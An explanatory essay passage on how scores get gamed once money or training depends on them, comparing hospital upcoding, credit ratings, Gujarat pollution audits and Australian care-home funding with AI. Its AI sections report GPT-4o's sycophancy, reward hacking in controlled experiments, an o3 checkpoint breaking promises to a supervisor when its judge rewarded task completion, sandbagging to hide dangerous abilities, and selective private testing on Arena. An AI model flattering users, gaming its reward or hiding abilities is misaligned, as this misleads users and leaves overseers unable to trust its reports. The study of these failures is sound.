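Homes will find it much harder to hide a fall from this measure, but their ratings will then depend partly on hospital bills. A home could keep its rate down by not sending a resident to hospital after a fall, which would be worse for her than leaving the fall off a form. CMS could watch for this by checking whether hospital visits for minor injuries drop at the same homes once the ratings change.

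## When an AI's reward signal is also its test

An AI model's score can become inflated without anyone misreporting anything, unlike a nursing home's fall count, which is too low when someone leaves a fall off a form. A developer who tests the model with the same score used to train it may not notice the inflation.

### How a reward signal changes a model

A chatbot begins as a model that predicts text, and its developer then trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, a reward signal makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several signals at this stage, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

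Suppose a judge gives an answer 7 points if it is right and 3 if it is wrong, plus an extra point, which nobody has noticed, if it flatters the user. Before training, the model is right 60% of the time and flatters the user 50% of the time, so its average score is 5.9. After training, those rates are 65% and 95%, and its average score is 6.55. Only 0.2 of the 0.65-point increase comes from more right answers.

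New questions wouldn't expose the problem if the same judge marked them, because the fault is in the marking. A study of the judge done before training wouldn't expose it either. If untrained versions of the model all flatter about equally often, the extra point for flattery hardly affects comparisons between them. It starts to matter when training pushes the model towards flattery, and the earlier study then stops being a good guide. In the same way, a validation study of a school test can stop applying once its results have consequences.

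AI researchers have known for years that training a model too hard against a learned judge can keep raising its score while its answers get worse by a separate standard. Gao and colleagues found this in early work, which *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) summarises.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it gave users pleasing answers even when those answers didn't serve them. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

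The update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before releasing a new version, OpenAI also runs an A/B test that compares it with the existing one on a small number of users. The company says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User approval therefore helped both to train the update and to get it released. The people in the test may never have rated a response used in training, but if users in general tend to reward flattery, they probably will too.

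Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. Among these, users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

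OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It weighed their impressions against good results from its own tests and the user trial, and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its account doesn't separate thumbs-up rates from the other trial results, so we can't tell how much those rates influenced the decision.

The thumbs data may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy either. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic. In combination, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries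 also report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's own tests also looked good, so reusing user approval doesn't fully explain the release. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company had instructed its models to avoid it in its published guidelines. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Expert testing was the only check that found something wrong, and the testers weren't specifically looking for sycophancy.

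### What user approval is worth

OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It also sets targets for user numbers, and it missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of that year (Wall Street Journal, cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026). By the April update, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI tracks this share because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

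The best evidence that training on approval increases use comes from Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They report that relying more on user feedback significantly increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. That is one insider's description, without a figure. Daily users don't necessarily pay, so the dollar value of a higher thumbs-up rate remains unknown.

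Flattery isn't always good for business, though. The most vocal users hated HH and complained as soon as it came out. People may approve of a flattering answer when they read it and still tire of a chatbot that praises everything. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to consider more than thumbs-up ratings.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

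The rollback only partly fixed the problem. It restored a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. This also shows a weakness of A/B tests, in which a new version can look no worse than the old one when both have the same fault.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues,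 he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from that training.

OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people and reported that many of them objected. Their loyalty may be sincere, but OpenAI can learn little from it about whether the model was good for them.

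### A correct reward that taught the wrong lesson

Outsiders can't rerun the GPT-4o update, but several research teams have studied the same problem under controlled conditions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used a reward that never marked a wrong answer as right. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions with four options and trained ten fairly small language models on them. The right answer was always option A in one version of the training, while in the other it could be any of the four options for the same questions. They then tested every model on 135 new questions with the right answers in random positions.

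After training on shuffled options, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the test questions right and chose A 26% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 25%. A developer would have seen excellent results in training, where choosing A earned full marks. Not every model relied on this shortcut, and the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family kept most of their accuracy.

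Some models could still do the mathematics even when they chose the wrong answer. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was asked how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly worked out $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of that model's test answers. A stricter check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found this pattern in only 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but on either count the test score understates how often the model worked out the right answer.

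More training on shuffled questions repaired some models better than others. It almost eliminated the mismatch between reasoning and answer in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. But in two of the three training runs, a smaller Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions about other subjects, such as biology and logic. A developer who checked only the mathematics score could miss this. The experiment used an unusually strong and obvious shortcut, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in commercial training.

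### Training judge against independent judge

*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained at LinkedIn to read a member's profile and suggest a short job search. A good suggestion includes the person's role and skills but leaves out details, such as the current employer, that would narrow the results too much. During training, an AI judge scored each suggestion against written criteria, on a scale from −1 to 1.

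Under an early set of criteria that didn't penalise copying, the model learned to paste long pieces of the profile into its suggestions, which averaged 106 characters, up from 14 before this training. The team rewrote the criteria to penalise copying. For GRPO, one of the four training algorithms, it also tried a fixed rule that gave the lowest score to any suggestion repeating six consecutive words or a date range from the profile.

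The team then scored the results with the training judge and with a larger AI judge from another company that was not used in training. The table shows the change from the model's score before reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Change by training judge | Change by independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the copying rule | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| RLOO | +0.24 | +0.09 |
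| PPO | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| GRPO without the copying rule | +0.09 | −0.04 |

The training judge measured 2.4 times as much improvement as the independent judge for the best method. The last row is more worrying, because the training judge measured an improvement where the independent judge measured a slight decline, though that decline is only just larger than the margin of error of about 0.03. The training judge was still somewhat useful, since both judges ranked the methods in much the same order.

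The 2.4 figure probably overstates how much training had corrupted the score. The independent judge used one extra criterion, and Liu and colleagues don't separate the effect of that criterion from that of changing judges. The independent judge also gave the model a much higher starting score, 0.60 compared with 0.28, which left less room to improve. If both scales have a maximum of 1, the best method closed 37% of the gap to that maximum according to the training judge and 27% according to the independent one, a ratio of about 1.4. The team could have isolated the effect of training by having both judges apply the same criteria to the same suggestions, then comparing their disagreement before and after training.

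### Honesty that depends on the judge

An independent judge may not be enough if a model has learned to work out what judges in general reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the judge rewards. As long as the judge rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's wishes act alike, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart.

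To put a judge's preferences in conflict with those of company leaders, the researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run and trained them further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents described a judge that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve the information in a prompt or recognise a test.

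Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the judge rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the judge rewarded honesty. For the early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could benefit from falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

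The late copy broke only 9% of its promises, but it broke most of them when it had learned something different about the judge. The 9% rate would look fairly good in a safety report, but it is little evidence of how the copy would behave with a different judge, or with none.

The team also tested matters of taste, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Again, the late copy sided with the judge against users and company leaders more than the early one did, while its choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little. The method also gave sensible results on a model that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, it shifted towards the judge's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, the increase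 was much smaller, from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the coding-style results, including that later copies absorb the documents better, and found none that could account for them. However, the increase comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The copies also had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 model that the public used. Safety training might reduce the problem, or it might only teach the model more about what judges reward, as the team warns in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

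### How far the comparison with upcoding goes

A hospital that upcodes and a model that flatters both raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In both cases, the score becomes less informative as the pressure to raise it grows, and people who had no part in that pressure may rely on the result. Frankel and Kartik's advice to give less weight to a score that can be manipulated also seems to fit the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI relied too heavily on user approval.

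A reward signal can distort an AI's behaviour without anyone intending it. A hospital coder usually has to know that a diagnosis pays before adding it for the money, but a model earns no income from its score, and training simply reinforces the responses that score higher. From GPT-5.1 onwards, for example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins unusually often, though nobody at the company wanted this or stood to gain from it. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and training spread the habit to other modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

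The fines and audits that deter hospitals therefore have no direct equivalent for a model, although they could influence its developer. But the developer has mixed interests. Medicare loses money when an insurer exaggerates a patient's illness, so it has a reason to check. An AI company whose users enjoy flattery may benefit when its model flatters them, at least for a while, and public leaderboards can give it another reason to want high scores.

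Correcting the score doesn't repair the model either. Removing a false diagnosis leaves the patient unchanged, but training has already changed the model, which may keep the behaviour after the developer fixes the reward, as some of the models that learned to choose A did. OpenAI removed the signal that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. Staff noticed the same tendency to mention goblins when they tested GPT-5.5.

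Developers have a large advantage over Medicare because they can rerun training with a single change and measure the difference. To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC has to assume that people in private plans and traditional Medicare are about equally healthy. The LinkedIn team trained the same model with and without its copying rule. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 training runs that each emphasised or suppressed one value, such as mentorship. Sycophancy scores ended above the average for neutral training in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value, and below it in all 20 that suppressed one. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the effect of any single value was uncertain, since the margin of error overlapped that of neutral training in 38 of the 40 runs.

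Reruns are expensive for large models, and testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effects, as OpenAI found. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 training runs. Some causes may also lie outside the reward signal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for instance, looks for the origins of sycophancy in the text that models learn from earlier in training.

A rerun is also only as reliable as the measure used to compare the results, which is one reason developers keep some tests out of training. If LinkedIn's team had relied on its training judge alone, GRPO without the copying rule would have seemed to improve the starting model.

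## When an AI evaluation also earns money

People can have a financial interest in a test's result even when the test is kept out of training. A developer can use a good score to sell its model, and may use the same score to decide whether to release it. The evaluator, the organisation that runs the test, also has a financial interest if the companies it ranks are its customers. It mainly wants large customers to keep buying, which could influence the rules it sets for everyone. Both interests are present at Arena, which runs the best-known public ranking of AI models.

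### How Arena ranks models and earns its money

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later operated as LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking.

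Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. A simple win rate would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Bradley–Terry instead looks for the set of scores that best fits all the results at once, so a win against a strong model counts for more. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

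1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

In September 2025 LMArena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations, which offered customers detailed analysis of how models perform with its users, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times. By December the service was earning at a rate of $30 million a year, and by June 2026 the rate had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue is less secure than subscription income. The customers include businesses that use AI and the labs that develop it. The labs also benefit from the free public ranking, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite when they launch models.

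The clearest financial tie between Arena and the companies it ranks is through sales. TechCrunch (2026) has called those companies Arena's "backers", but the investors listed in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) are mostly venture capital firms.

Arena promises to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of Arena's commercial interests. It has good reason to keep that promise, because customers would pay little for results that nobody trusted. Its staff don't cast the votes, but they decide which models are compared, how often, and how many unreleased versions a developer may test.

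Evaluators also choose how to score behaviour that users don't vote on. Steerability, one of Arena's newer measures, used to reward a model for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September 2026 Arena changed the measure to give credit for getting things right the first time, and noted in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the old version had missed an advantage of the newest leading models. The change makes sense, and Arena explained it publicly to "the community and our customers", but it shows how much discretion an evaluator has, even over a ranking built from users' behaviour.

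### Private tests before Llama 4

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there as "summit", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Arena reports the results privately to the developer and publishes scores only for models that the developer makes public. A developer can therefore test many versions, release the one that scored best and keep the other scores private.

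Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for such tests between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

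To find out what a developer could gain, researchers submitted two copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The researchers' simulations are harder to use. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen.

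Private testing can also give a developer more training data, because developers can collect the questions users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received less than 30%. The team then trained a model on different mixtures of data. When the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

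Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair point about the size of the effect. But the model improved a lot on one kind of test and little elsewhere, which is what we would expect if it had learned to suit the test.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Identical copies of a model get different scores because different users test them with different questions. Suppose a model's true score is 1200 and its measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about right for 1,200 votes in evenly matched contests. If a developer tests several identical copies and publishes only the highest score, the expected published score rises with the number of copies.

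| Identical copies tested | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

The model is equally good in every row. The extra points are luck, which the developer has selected by discarding the unlucky copies.

New votes gradually remove the error. If the best of 27 copies scores 1220 on 1,200 votes and then receives 2,400 more, its expected score over all 3,600 votes falls to about 1207. If Arena counted only the new votes, the expected score would be 1200.

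Actual versions of a model differ, so picking the highest-scoring one also brings a real gain. Suppose the versions' true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 then has an expected measured score of about 1228. That includes 14 points of luck, which new votes would remove, and 14 points of real advantage with Arena's voters, which would remain.

The other 14 points may not help people who use the model elsewhere. They reflect what Arena's voters prefer, which could include flattery or an attractive layout as well as correct answers. When Meta launched Llama 4, it entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena from the one it released for download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human preferences. A good score for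 that entry was little guide to the model customers could actually get.

### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. This is plausible, since by the method used for the table, the best of 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each would gain about 14 points.

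Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical Cohere models overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is true, but the researchers already knew the models were identical. They were arguing that a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will benefit from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer can use it. It also says it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere on the main ranking, and say that Cohere submitted these for the study's experiments and had never tested models privately before.

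Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers had put open models' share at under 9%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in the researchers' data brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first responses did not address the hidden scores. He argued that Arena is encouraging developers to game the ranking if they can test dozens of versions and publish only the winner. The public also loses evidence about how good a developer's models usually are.

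Arena at first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, any model that a developer tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes, though the rules don't give a number. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from voting.

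These changes should remove most of the luck from a winning score. They don't reveal the losing scores, because developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is finished. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, but the 2026 rules do neither.

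### Opposite incentives in safety tests

A high score on a general test of ability attracts customers, but one on a test of dangerous abilities can be expensive. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tied model release decisions to thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, its developer may have to add safeguards or delay the release. Safeguards take time to build and sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys paying users.

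A capability test and a safety test can measure the same skill. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company fix its own code, but it can also help a criminal break into someone else's. The developer would like the capability test to show that the model is strong and the safety test to show that it is safe.

A higher acuity class brings an Australian care home both more income and more duties, so the two incentives at least partly offset each other. This offset is missing when an AI model's sales and safeguards depend on separate tests. A developer can work hard to raise the score that sells the model and do less to find the abilities that would trigger safeguards.

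A company that benefits financially from a low score wouldn't have to falsify anything to get one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. If testers give it twenty attempts instead of one and count any success, its success rate rises to 88%. The higher figure may be the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, but it takes more work to produce and is more likely to cross a threshold. Better tools and instructions can raise the result in the same way. A low score may therefore mean that the model is safe or that the testers didn't try very hard.

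A model can also be made to hide an ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping most of their performance on general questions. This shows that a developer could produce the combination of scores it wanted, but not that any developer has done so.

The thresholds and their costs are documented, but the claim that developers test less thoroughly to avoid them is inferred from their incentives. Some evidence points the other way. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, saying it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although its tests had not established that it did. A developer also has reasons to find dangers before the public does, since a disaster could hurt it far more than a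 delay. It might even welcome a high score as proof that its model is powerful.

Other safety tests measure bad behaviour, such as biased or toxic answers. A good result on these tests makes a model easier to sell and release, so its developer has two reasons to prefer a lenient test. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. One, who had worked on evaluation for more than ten years, thought that companies often publish such benchmarks partly for public relations. Interviewees in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. With only five interviewees, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, the study can't show how common this is, and none of the benchmarks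 they described measured dangerous abilities.

In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents partly on how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely report finishing a task. Developers will presumably want to advertise a high rank on it as much as one on the main leaderboard.

### What changes when developers pay the evaluator

The evidence about Arena doesn't show that anyone has bought a better rank. Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, five months before Arena began to sell evaluations, so the data can't show whether the new business changed how Arena treats developers. If large companies got better access before then, the cause may have been something other than sales. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to large developers.

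Dave and colleagues studied the effect of payment in a simulated market with six AI developers, an evaluator, investors, a regulator and 51 groups of users. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules made the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator. In one experiment, the evaluator became a company that charged a fee for each submission. Developers could submit up to ten times a round and publish their best result. Those that paid also got an early indication of how new benchmarks would weigh different skills.

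The researchers ran this market twice with language models and compared each run with a matching one in which the evaluator was not a company. The average gap between published scores and users' satisfaction grew by 0.011 in one comparison and 0.008 in the other. These changes are small, given that most of the developers' skills start between 0.25 and 0.55 in the simulation. One developer also gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average while devoting less of its budget to safety.

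The researchers had only two runs, so they claim to have found the direction of an effect but not its size. Even the direction follows largely from the design, because publishing the best of ten results raises scores without making users any happier. The results from the language models and the fixed rules also differed on whether the market became more concentrated. None of the changes let the evaluator score a paying customer more generously, so the experiment doesn't test the most obvious worry about paid evaluation.

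Credit ratings provide a better test. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies in the United States used to charge the investors who read their ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those years, only Moody's, of the two, earned income from the companies it rated.

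*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it started to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds from which S&P could expect higher fees and in bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers have more to gain from a generous rating.

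The comparison with Moody's makes this strong evidence. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's. S&P may have been too strict before, so the study doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong. But if S&P had only corrected its standards, we would not expect the correction to be larger where fees were higher.

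Ratings also gained a second use in 1975, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from agencies it recognised to set how much capital brokers must hold. A good rating was then valuable even to a broker who didn't believe it, because it reduced the capital required. Issuers were paying for a score that affected both what investors thought and what regulators allowed. After the 2008 financial crisis, in which many highly rated mortgage investments failed, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

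Arena differs from a rating agency because users decide the winner of each contest and a public model can appear on the leaderboard even if its developer doesn't buy the paid service. S&P's experience is more relevant when a developer hires an auditor to certify its model, especially if the developer can't sell the model without the certificate.

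## Giving the measuring to someone with nothing to gain

Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began to charge the companies it rated, so an obvious remedy is to stop those being audited from hiring their own auditors. Governments have rarely tried this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They designed one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested it in a two-year experiment.

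### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary scheme, the factory chooses a certified private auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports the readings to the factory and the regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm can't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

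Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 of which were randomly chosen to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half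 earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Late in the second year the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The first two rows of the table cover dust and soot from boilers, and the third covers all the pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
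| Colleges' dust readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without standing out. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though the 39% in the first row shows that some auditors were still inventing convenient readings.

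In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest firms choosing to work under the new rules.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly. The regulator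 threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The new rules combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, central payment would leave lenient auditors with the most work. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements would still have a reason to make them up. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant.

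The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and there was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

An auditor with nothing to gain from the result may also have no reason to do the work well. The Gujarat scheme stopped rewarding auditors for low readings, and then began to reward them for accurate ones. It could reward accuracy only because the colleges supplied another measurement to compare with the auditor's.

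More frequent measurement seems to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), describes a second experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The researchers think the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

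They tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the damage that pollution does. The cost figure includes the auditors' extra work, the repeat checks and the plants' spending on equipment for cleaner production, but it omits their other spending on cleaner production. The experiment was also short, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

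### When Australian care homes scored their own residents

Australia's reform was much larger, but the government didn't run it as an experiment. Before October 2022, care homes scored their own residents using the Aged Care Funding Instrument (ACFI). Nurses or hired consultants rated each resident's needs as nil, low, medium or high in three areas: daily living, behaviour and complex health care. In 2020–21, rating a resident high instead of medium in daily living brought the home another A$32 a day, or nearly A$12,000 a year.

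The Australian Government's *Residential aged care funding arrangements* set out the case for replacing this instrument in 2021. Between April and June 2019, government reviewers re-examined 1,808 of the homes' claims. They reduced 708 (39.2%) and raised 7 (0.4%). Ordinary mistakes should have been split more evenly between claims that were too high and too low.

But 39.2% is a poor estimate of how often homes overstated needs across the country. If reviewers picked claims that looked too high, they would have found more errors, and more of them in the homes' favour, than in a random sample. The reviewers also worked for the department that paid the subsidy, so their employer saved money when they reduced a claim. The share of claims they reduced ranged from 24% in Western Australia to 51% in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory.

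The pattern of spending also suggests gaming. By 2016 the government had raised its five-year forecast for residential care by A$3.8 billion, but residents' frailty did not seem to have increased enough to explain the rise. Claims had grown mostly for complex health care, and only in some parts of the sector. The growth coincided with the spread of specialist staff to manage claiming and of services that let homes compare their claims with those of other homes.

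Homes spent an estimated A$200 million a year on specialist claims staff and consultants, based on data from 80 providers. Some consultants worked on a "no win no fee" basis. The government employed about 50 people to check the claims, and they reduced them by A$75 million in 2018–19.

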